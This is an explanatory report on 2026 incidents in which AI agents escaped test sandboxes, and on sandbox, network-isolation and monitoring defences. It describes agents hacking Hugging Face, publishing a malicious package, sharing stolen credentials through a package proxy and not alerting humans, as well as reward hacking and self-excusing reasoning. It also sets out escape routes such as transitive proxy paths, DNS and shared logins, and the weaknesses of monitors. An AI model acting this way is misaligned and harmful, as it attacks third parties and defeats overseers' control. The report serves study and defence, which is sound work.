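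The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials come closest to fitting the classic argument, because they treated access as worth having before they knew what they would use it for. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them but hoped to find something useful there. Still, the agents wanted access so that they or other agents could pass the test, and the investigators did not report any seeking it for a larger project of their own.

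The agents' behaviour fits the part about survival less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had less to lose. Helping the group also went beyond each agent's assigned task. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks this training carried over to the improvised message board.

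The agents generally understood that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

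### What training had rewarded

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. When a model does this during reinforcement learning, it becomes more likely to do it again.

OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the site gave it no way to set one. It searched its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack.

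Training may have taught the model a habit of looking for flaws in its surroundings whenever it gets stuck. A model with that habit might probe even when it has no good reason to expect a benefit, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done. In the classic argument, by contrast, an AI looks for a way out because it has concluded that access would help.

A rising rate does not prove that the rewards caused it, because the model was also becoming more capable. Anthropic has better evidence from a simplified simulation it built of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws so easy to exploit that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, and that version attacked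 in 38% of runs. The simulation left out much of the real incident, but the comparison suggests that rewarding shortcuts can make a model willing to attack a third party.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real organisations because they believed the organisations were part of a simulation. It based this claim on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet simulated. Axios repeated the claim, writing that Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation". If that is right, the model did not intend to attack anyone outside the exercise.

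Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. Besides reading what the models did and wrote, it used a method called resampling: it took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, changed the evidence in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop more often.

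The models were not looking for a way out. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

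Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas in the original run the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task. When Anthropic interrupted the record to ask about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them up to 88% of the time soon after choosing its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

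Anthropic concluded that its models had two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying. When its researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found only weak signs of unspoken doubt, and they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic withdrew the July claim because a model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence when those reasons excuse its behaviour.

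Claude Opus 4.7 had a different justification. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns from the incident, it interacted with the company's website about 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

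In these reruns, the model starts partway through a record that already contains its earlier bad behaviour, and it may simply carry on in the same way. The comparisons between altered and unaltered records are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Do newer models behave better?

To see how models behave from the start of a task, Anthropic built new tests on a simulated internet. One was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. A model counted as severely harmful if, for example, it planted a malicious package, faked an identity or broke into a third party's system. Another test gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

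| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier in that test, and the models did not improve steadily from one to the next. Attempts to leave declined more clearly in ordinary technical work, where Mythos 5.1 made none.

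The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an AI ran each exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Some of those runs may therefore show a model recognising a test, which is a problem Anthropic could not remove. But Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

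Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it concluded that leaving out a set of training tasks it had prepared probably contributed. The tasks were impossible to complete, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

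### What instructions can do

ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents discussed this rule at length and went to enormous effort to get around it. The agents treated the rule as a fact about how the scorer worked, which gave them a reason to attack the scorer.

Broader instructions seem to work better. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software instead of the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI reports a similar drop with the setup for Codex, its programming agent, whose instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Since the instructions and the software changed together, it is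 not clear how much of the drop came from the instructions.

An instruction can also lose its effect as a model keeps working. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions, with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Agents may work for hundreds or thousands of turns, so developers need to test whether agents still follow their initial instructions near the end of a task.

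### How far the premise holds

The evidence supports the modest claim that a confined AI can have a reason to reach outside its sandbox whenever its task seems to require something the sandbox lacks. Scientific American points out that an agent can cause damage without an agenda of its own. That claim is enough to argue against relying on a short list of permitted actions, because an agent can escape through a flaw in a package proxy whether it wants power or a passing score.

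Much less evidence supports the idea that these models seek outside access whatever their goal. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and two of the models readily tried to quit or accepted when Anthropic offered them the chance to quit. These findings do not rule out that future systems could seek access whatever their goal. A model with a broad, long-running goal would have more uses for outside access than one trying to pass a single test, and few of the 2026 cases involved such a goal.

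The models in these cases were also working without their usual misuse filters. Removing the filters lets an attack continue, though it does not give a model a reason to attack. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate checker in Claude Code, which reviews an agent's actions before they run, would have stopped two of the three. The checker would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, partly because they looked like a normal hacking exercise.

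Most customers also don't ask a model to break into a computer and then leave it working on an impossible task for days. The 82% and 31% from Anthropic's hacking exercise are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would misbehave. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear sign of it outside testing.

People sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI did with its spreadsheet task in May. Missing files, expired passwords and broken links are common in ordinary work, and any of them can make a task impossible. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that produced harmful behaviour in its tests arise in real use.

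## How are sandboxes supposed to hold, and where do they fall short?

No operator can be sure that an agent will never get stuck on a task and look for a way out, so the sandbox has to hold if that happens. Almost every sandbox is made of software and holds only if that software is correct. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that has to work for a barrier to hold. A small base gives an attacker fewer places to find a flaw and gives people some chance of checking all of it.

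In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed the available barriers: the rules of a programming language, operating-system permissions, virtual machines and physical separation. They thought none of these was enough alone. Containers, which many operators now use for agents, build on operating-system permissions.

| Barrier | What enforces it | What has to be correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | The language's own rules | The language's tools, every library the program uses, the hardware | Rules out many existing programs |
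| Operating-system permissions | The kernel | The kernel and the list of permissions | Somebody has to work out what each program needs |
| Container | The host computer's kernel | The kernel, the container software and its settings | Very little |
| Virtual machine | The processor and the hypervisor | The hypervisor, the devices it simulates, the processor | Slower starts, more memory, trouble with graphics chips |
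| Separate hardware | The lack of a connection | The wiring and the habits of the staff | Slow and awkward work |

### Language rules and operating-system permissions

In principle, a program that contains no network commands can't open a network connection, even if it is a clever AI. In practice, widely used languages such as C++ let small programming mistakes corrupt the computer's memory, and an attacker can use the corruption to make a program do things that aren't in its code. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, but programs written in them usually call libraries written in languages that don't. Even flawless software depends on the hardware, and Babcock and colleagues pointed to a defect in memory chips that let a program alter memory it had no permission to change.

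Language rules also do little to confine an agent that can type commands, since it can start any program on the machine. Some agent software blocks a list of dangerous commands instead, but an agent can often get the same effect with a different command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of the software that runs agents' commands. One of those papers tested 1,709 lists of blocked commands from GitHub and found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround.

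Operating-system permissions are harder to get around. To open a file or send a message, a program has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call, which the kernel can deny. A Linux feature called seccomp lets a program give up most kinds of system call before it runs any risky code. The kernel then blocks those calls even if an attacker takes over the program.

Anthropic uses permissions of this kind for Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer. Commands inside the sandbox can read files but can change only those in the project folder, and they have no network access by default. The sandbox adds little delay and cut permission requests by 84%. Having fewer requests also helped security, because users had been approving about 93% of them and paying less attention as they piled up. The weak point is a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to apply the restrictions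 to each command. A tired user or a persuasive instruction hidden in a file can lead that program to run a command without the restrictions.

### Why a shared kernel makes containers weaker

Programs in a container send system calls to the host computer's kernel, which also serves every other container on that host. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a flaw in the code for any that the container is allowed to use could let an agent take over the kernel. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, the manual for the software METR uses to run its tests, code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. That would include the other containers and any monitoring software on the same host.

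The software that creates containers can also have flaws. Rashidi describes one in runc, a widely used program of this kind, that let a specially made container reach the host's files until the developers fixed it. Settings matter just as much. The models in SandboxEscapeBench escaped most easily from containers with far more privileges than they needed.

AISI warns operators not to rely on giving the agent an ordinary user account inside its container, because a capable model may become the administrator there. By default, its Inspect software also blocks containers from changing files on the host. An agent with that power could rewrite the settings for later tests to give them more privileges. Inspect does not check whether the operator has installed the latest security updates, so an operator who follows all its defaults can still run a container with a published flaw.

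Operators accept these weaknesses because containers start quickly, use little memory and run almost any program. METR's software uses an ordinary container for most tests unless the operator chooses something stricter.

Google's gVisor is a compromise. It puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent and the real one. An attack written for the Linux kernel reaches gVisor's kernel instead, so the agent would need a flaw in gVisor. Even then, it would have only gVisor's restricted access to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat product. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, which compared several such designs, places them on a spectrum by how much of the kernel's work moves out of the host and into an isolated environment.

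### Virtual machines, large and small

In a virtual machine, the agent's programs send their system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To get further, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor, or a device that the hypervisor's software simulates, such as a disk or network card. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container mainly because the agent has to defeat a second barrier after the kernel and has fewer ways to interact with it.

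A hypervisor can still be a large target. *Firecracker* (Colyer, 2020) reports that KVM and QEMU, a popular hypervisor combination, contain more than a million lines of code and need up to 270 different system calls. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor's software may be able to use those calls against the host. Much of the code lets the software run almost any operating system with almost any device, which a sandbox for one agent rarely needs.

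Amazon needed to run small programs for many customers on shared computers, and traditional virtual machines were too slow and heavy for their needs. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the company released its solution, Firecracker, in 2018. Its engineers started from an existing program and removed more than half the code. Firecracker has 96% fewer lines than QEMU, as Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*. The engineers could leave so much out because they knew exactly what the machine would be used for. Firecracker still relies on KVM, so the code that has to be trusted includes more than Firecracker's own.

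These small machines have greatly reduced the time and memory that strong isolation requires. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, reports that each one starts in about an eighth of a second and uses about 3 megabytes of extra memory. They are also no longer only for large companies. University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* explains to programmers how to run everyday coding agents in small virtual machines instead of containers.

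According to extracts in Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits concluded in August 2026 that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, though it found Firecracker a much harder target.

### What the stronger barriers cost

METR offers a "strict" level that normally puts agents behind gVisor or in small virtual machines. Most of its tasks run there without changes, but in the virtual machines, older 32-bit programs usually fail to start, and some web browsers can't set up their own internal sandboxes. One locked-down arrangement records every program before letting it start. With the recording on, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 without it. When 64 such loops ran at once, the difference disappeared. The slowdown therefore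 comes from the recording rather than the virtual machine itself, and it barely affects some kinds of work.

None of METR's hardened sandboxes can give an agent access to a graphics chip, which AI developers use to train and run models. An operator who needs one at the strict level has to make an exception, and that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container. METR advises compensating with measures such as cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely or using a dedicated machine.

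Babcock and colleagues had identified the same problem by 2017. The driver software that controls a graphics chip is large and needs direct access to the hardware. Babcock's slides quote a former Nvidia developer who estimated that one such driver had 1–2 million lines of code, plus about another million for each programming interface it supported. An agent that does AI research is likely to need these chips, so some of the work developers would most like to confine may get the weaker barrier.

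Isolation can also hide an agent from a network's defenders. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to run in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Two of its six main protections are outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent took full control inside. But companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect records of what happened, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

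The virtual machine also made the product less reliable. At first, the program that runs the agent was inside the virtual machine too, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program out and left the agent's code inside. It thinks this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach.

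### Separate hardware

An operator can run the sandbox on a dedicated computer with no network connection, an arrangement known as an air gap. The agent then has no hypervisor to attack and no way to contact services on other machines.

Air gaps are hard to maintain. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to create unintended connections while working around technical problems. A computer also gives off radio signals, and a program can vary them by changing what it calculates. This is a physical version of the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973. Shielding against these signals exists, but mainly for military use.

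An air gap also doesn't protect the test itself. An agent that controls the whole computer could falsify the records of what it did, or alter the software built into the machine's parts so that its changes survive when staff wipe the disk. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to protect its logs and return the hardware to a clean state after each test.

A complete gap is also harder to use with a modern agent. The model usually runs outside the sandbox, but with a complete gap it has to be on the same side as the sandbox. A tester who can reach a model only through its developer's online service therefore can't use this arrangement. A developer with its own computers could, but its agents couldn't load live web pages or download new software packages.

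### What a proof can establish

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a kernel has no mistakes, because testing can find mistakes but can't establish that none remain. People write an exact description of what the kernel should do, then prove that its code never does anything else. Another program checks every step of the proof.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. It is very small, with about 10,000 lines of verified code, and leaves jobs such as running most devices to separate programs. The proofs show that its code behaves exactly as its specification requires. On some types of computer, they also cover the instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the code.

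Further proofs show that, in the set-ups they apply to, a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its secrets through the channels the proof covers. The seL4 project says that testing and use have revealed no functional errors in the verified code since the first proof in 2009. That record is the best reason to think that a barrier of modest size can be flawless.

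The proofs also depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code are correct in the version for ARM processors, with a similar amount in other versions.
- About 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
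- Nobody is passing secrets through the timing of events, because the proof of secrecy does not cover that.

Several of these matter for confining an AI. Graphics chips can write directly to memory, so an operator who adds one has to trust or verify the software that controls it. Lampson's program that signals by varying how hard the computer works would also fall outside the proof.

The proof of isolation also doesn't help if an operator configures the system to let two programs change each other's data. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not by itself provide a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. Andronick also warns that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.

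An agent that writes software relies on Linux and its thousands of tools, which seL4 does not provide. An operator could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, probably on a computer with several processor cores. But the seL4 project says people have found defects in unverified parts of seL4, including its support for multiple cores and for Intel's virtual-machine features. For now, the proof offers less assurance for the machines that agents normally use than for small, fixed systems.

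### Layers that fail separately

Since no practical barrier is certain to hold, Babcock and colleagues recommended defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one failure does not expose everything. They advised using different kinds of barriers, because two of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a container and the virtual machine around it each have a 10% chance of having a flaw that the agent can use. If those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both barriers have such a flaw. But if half of each barrier's risk comes from one component that both rely on, that chance rises to a little over 5%.

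Layers also slow an escape, because an agent usually can't examine the outer barrier until it has broken the inner one, and every attempt gives the operator a chance to notice. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted to put alarms in the outer layers, where an agent would find them harder to detect and switch off. Alarms help only if somebody acts on them, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

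It is hard to say how much safer one combination is than another because, as Rashidi found, researchers test sandbox designs against attackers but almost never compare them on the same benchmark. An operator can reason that a small virtual machine should be safer than a container, but can't look up how much safer.

### Matching the sandbox to the risk

Babcock and colleagues sorted protections into light, medium and heavy according to how much they burden the developer. AISI addressed a similar trade-off in its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which it released in August 2025 after finding that existing sandboxes were too limited for testing agents. Some, for instance, could run programs safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet.

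The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. One runs a few containers on a single computer and is easy to set up. Another uses Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many computers, for larger and more complicated tests. The third, which AISI intends for high-risk tests, uses Proxmox to run virtual machines. AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt parts of the toolkit.

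An accompanying guide covers three separate questions about each test, which are what tools the model may use and whether it may run code, how strongly the sandbox must protect the host computer, and which outside systems the model may contact over the network. A test may need strict limits in one of these areas and looser limits in another. An agent that analyses a file of harmless data with ordinary programs may need no network at all, while one that practises hacking may need a whole simulated network inside a virtual machine. The technical lead and a senior person responsible for the test decide together what its risks require. AISI's June 2026 engineering guide keeps this principle of matching containment to risk.

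Somebody has to judge the risk before the test, but the test is meant to find out what the model can do. Babcock and colleagues observed that a test of whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe, and concluded that a container should hold even if the AI turns out to be much more intelligent than expected. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue aims of its own. Its main worry at the time was that agents would damage computers by accident.

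Erring on the strict side reduces the harm from a wrong guess. METR's strict level stops a test from starting if one of the level's protections can't be applied, instead of letting the test run without it and without warning. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the kind of mistake that left Anthropic's tests online for months.

OpenAI has made a similar change. It said in its August report that high-risk or untrusted code from its models must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which restrict access to the host and surrounding systems. OpenAI has also begun using its own models to look for flaws in its research systems. A model that can find a way out can also help close it, provided OpenAI fixes the flaw before another agent uses it.

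### When the sandbox holds and the agent gets out anyway

A stronger sandbox alone would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, because an agent in a perfect virtual machine could still have sent the same requests to the flawed package proxy.

The agents' message board did not depend on a weak sandbox either. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed test isolation as a requirement for a container, so that experiments running at the same time would have no way to communicate. Separate containers could not ensure this isolation because every agent could leave files in the same proxy.

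Babcock and colleagues also marked this danger in a diagram of a layered container. Most of its arrows lead from one layer to the next, but a few start at the AI's outputs and skip several layers. They considered these routes more important to defend because each one leaves fewer layers between the AI and the outside than the design suggests. A proxy that accepts an agent's requests creates such a route, and so does a web-search tool that runs outside the sandbox. METR advises operators to treat enabling a model developer's own search tool as granting network access.

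Anthropic similarly reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had built itself. A company's own connecting software may not have been through the years of attacks and repairs that widely used barriers have.

Even a formally verified kernel such as seL4 would not solve this. If an operator allows an agent to contact a package proxy, seL4 could guarantee that the agent's messages go only to that proxy, but the proof would not cover what the proxy does with them. To address this, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can reach. But agents that write software will still need packages, so they must be able to reach some service, and OpenAI has to secure that service as carefully as the sandbox.

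## How is network isolation supposed to close the route?

An agent that installs software has to reach at least one service. Network isolation lets the agent's operator choose that service, limit what the agent may send to it, and limit what the service may contact in turn. The strictest arrangement allows no connection at all, and the loosest leaves the whole internet open and relies on somebody noticing trouble.

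Most of these arrangements weaken one part of the argument that a short list of permitted actions can't contain an AI:

| Arrangement | Premise it weakens | Work it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| No connection (air gap) | The AI can use flaws through its permitted actions | Anything that needs only material staff brought in beforehand |
| One-way link | Inward: the same premise. Outward: the AI can find flaws, since it sees no replies | Inward: work on fresh data. Outward: delivering results |
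| Allowlist | The systems involved contain unknown flaws, since the AI can reach fewer of them | Work that needs a few known services |
| Package proxy or web cache | An outside system determines what a request does, since the operator's own service receives it first | Installing software, reading web pages |
| Limits on request types | The AI can use flaws through its permitted actions | Reading and downloading |
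| Open access with monitoring | None, but it may cut an attack short | Almost anything |

None of these measures gives an AI less reason to try to get out. Stricter isolation can add a reason by making more tasks impossible. OpenAI accidentally created an impossible task when it gave an offline agent a spreadsheet task whose files were online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to confirm first that each challenge has a solution.

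### No connection, or a connection in one direction

An agent behind an air gap can still analyse files, write programs and practise hacking on machines behind the gap. OpenAI has moved towards this kind of isolation since July. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes "building an offline world" for training and testing its most advanced models. An offline environment is not quite an air gap, because its computers may still be connected to other machines inside the company.

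The AI's results still have to leave the isolated network. If staff carry them to a connected computer and open them there, that computer becomes the receiving system, and the program that opens the file may have a flaw. The AI gets few attempts and no replies, so an attack is much less likely to work than over a network connection. The operator can reduce the chance further by accepting only plain text or numbers in a fixed format.

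A one-way link does some of this carrying automatically. The usual device, a data diode, has a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other, and no equipment for sending anything back, so a software flaw can't reverse the flow. An inward link lets the operator supply fresh data, but the agent can't send anything out, including a request for a software package it turns out to need. An outward link lets the agent deliver results, but the agent would have to attack the receiving system without seeing any response. That is difficult, though an agent that has practised on a copy of the receiving software might manage it.

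Diodes are awkward to use because most network software expects a reply to each message, so the operator needs special relay programs at both ends. If the operator installs one link in each direction, the connection is two-way again, though easier to inspect than an ordinary one.

### Blocking everything except a list

An allowlist lets the agent directly contact only approved systems, so flaws in the millions of others matter much less. Blocking only the destinations known to be dangerous fails whenever the operator overlooks one.

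Security specialists broadly agree on blocking network connections by default. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, considers this mandatory for agents because an open connection could let an outsider control the sandbox remotely. Since June 2025, the Australian government's *Guidelines for networking* (2026) has limited internet connections to devices that require them. Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also asks outside testers to allow only one connection out of the sandbox, to the service that runs the model, and to keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox.

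An allowlist can be long. When OpenAI gave its programming agent Codex internet access in 2025, it left access off by default and offered users a ready-made allowlist of package sites. Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, pointed out that the list had 71 addresses and that any of them might provide a way to leak data.

A site where programmers download code may also let visitors post code and comments, and a simple list of allowed addresses can't permit the downloading without the posting. In AISI's July test, where agents had open internet access, they left each other messages on GitHub, which many operators would put on an allowlist for programming work.

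### Stored packages and pages

Package proxies and web caches let agents do realistic work without contacting outside computers directly. A service that fetches packages or pages on demand needs its own internet connection, and a flaw in the service can let the agent use that connection, as happened with Artifactory. If staff instead fill the service in advance and then disconnect it, an agent that takes it over gains no route to the internet. But the agent can't install packages that staff didn't include, and the stored packages go out of date and may contain flaws that their makers have since fixed.

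OpenAI's old web cache supplied saved pages, but in May agents also sent requests through it that created material on Hugging Face. Under its new rules, OpenAI lets high-risk jobs use only a cached service, and only for specific work that needs it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research jobs can have pages fetched live. It has also removed Artifactory from its sandbox system.

A shared store also lets one agent leave material that other agents or machines may later use. In July, an agent got Artifactory to save the agent's own content under the name of a trusted item, so that a test machine might load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to become administrators again.

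*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If the operator discards a system after each run, later agents can't inherit anything from it.

### Limits on kinds of request

Codex users could also restrict their agent to three types of web request that normally only read data. This stops the agent from exploiting flaws that can only be triggered by submitting a form or uploading a file. But the restriction depends on websites treating these requests as read-only, and some don't. WebGPT's browsing depended on the same assumption.

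OpenAI's experience in July suggests how long such a limit may last. After agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request they could send to it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through by exploiting a different flaw. The restriction may well have blocked the routes OpenAI knew about, but it didn't block this one, which nobody had discovered when the restriction was set.

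### Open access with monitoring

The loosest arrangement leaves the internet open and relies on stopping an agent that misbehaves. AISI's July test worked this way, with only general security monitoring. AISI has since decided that its teams must justify giving agents internet access. It also promised to give its hacking exercises the finer network controls that all its other evaluations already had, and to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that these changes were in place and most evaluations could resume.

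After one of OpenAI's models went beyond its limits in a test involving Irregular on 29 July, the company similarly said it would review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop.

Monitoring has to be fast to be useful. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

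A response within an hour would have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access. But it would have been too slow to stop 15 systems from installing the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which PyPI removed within an hour.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the attack looked like, and the next attack may look different.

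To try to prevent harm before it occurs, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags a model's actions as suspicious if they involve aggressive probing of a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version during training, because a model that earns rewards by getting past a monitor might learn to evade monitors.

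False alarms are a serious problem for any monitor that checks many runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in 10,000 includes a real escape attempt, and that a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 runs, it would flag nine real attempts and about 1,000 ordinary runs. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, so staff might start to dismiss the alerts.

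Tripwires, which are decoys such as a password that opens nothing, produce fewer false alarms because an agent doing legitimate work rarely has a reason to touch them. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with programs that regularly test whether its other controls are working. Tripwires are less reliable in hacking tests, where an agent told to look for passwords may use a decoy as part of its assigned task.

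AI systems do much of this monitoring. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the three US agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. METR's president told Congress that leading companies rely on them almost entirely, because there is too much material for people to read. But another model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor, as Anthropic found when it tested one on the Mythos 5 incident.

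Simpler alarms respond to where data goes or how much of it leaves, so no one has to judge what an agent was thinking. An alarm of this kind caught AISI's agents. OpenAI is adding alarms for unusual volumes of traffic, which should help against the theft of large files but may miss a stolen access key, because a key fits in one short message.

### The indirect path

The route that OpenAI's agents took in July depended on three network rules:

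- sandbox → internet: **blocked**
- sandbox → package proxy: **permitted**
- package proxy → internet: **permitted**

Each rule is reasonable on its own, but the two connections they permit form a path from the sandbox through the package proxy to the internet, which the operator meant to block. The proxy is supposed to forward only package requests, so the path is useless to an attacker unless a flaw or a wrong setting removes that limit.

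An operator therefore has to follow every chain of permitted links, which is harder than checking each link separately. A company might have ten internal services that its sandboxes can reach and ten others that can reach the internet. If no link leads from the first group to the second, the sandboxes have no path out. But 100 such links are possible, and any one of them would create a path. An engineer might add one for a good reason without thinking about the sandboxes.

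Some supporting services are also easy to overlook. In *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (28 September 2026), Cerrudo reported that OpenAI had paused tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The agent used an unintended route through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. OpenAI had published its plan for stricter isolation the month before.

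That plan bars high-risk jobs from any internet access, "direct or transitive". In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had trusted Artifactory and now has to confine the services that high-risk jobs can reach.

### Shared logins and movable walls

Shared credentials make an indirect path easier to use and harder to close. Because many runs used the same Artifactory login, agents could leave files for one another. Once one agent found how to gain administrator access with that login, the same method could work for any run that used it. Staff also couldn't cancel the login for one agent without cancelling it for the rest.

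If each agent has its own login, the service can keep their files apart and record which agent did what. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can cancel quickly. A login that expires after an hour would be of little use to agents that find it on a message board the next day.

Some services can change the network rules, so an agent that gains access to them can create new openings. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and used them to create new public entry points, which potentially exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

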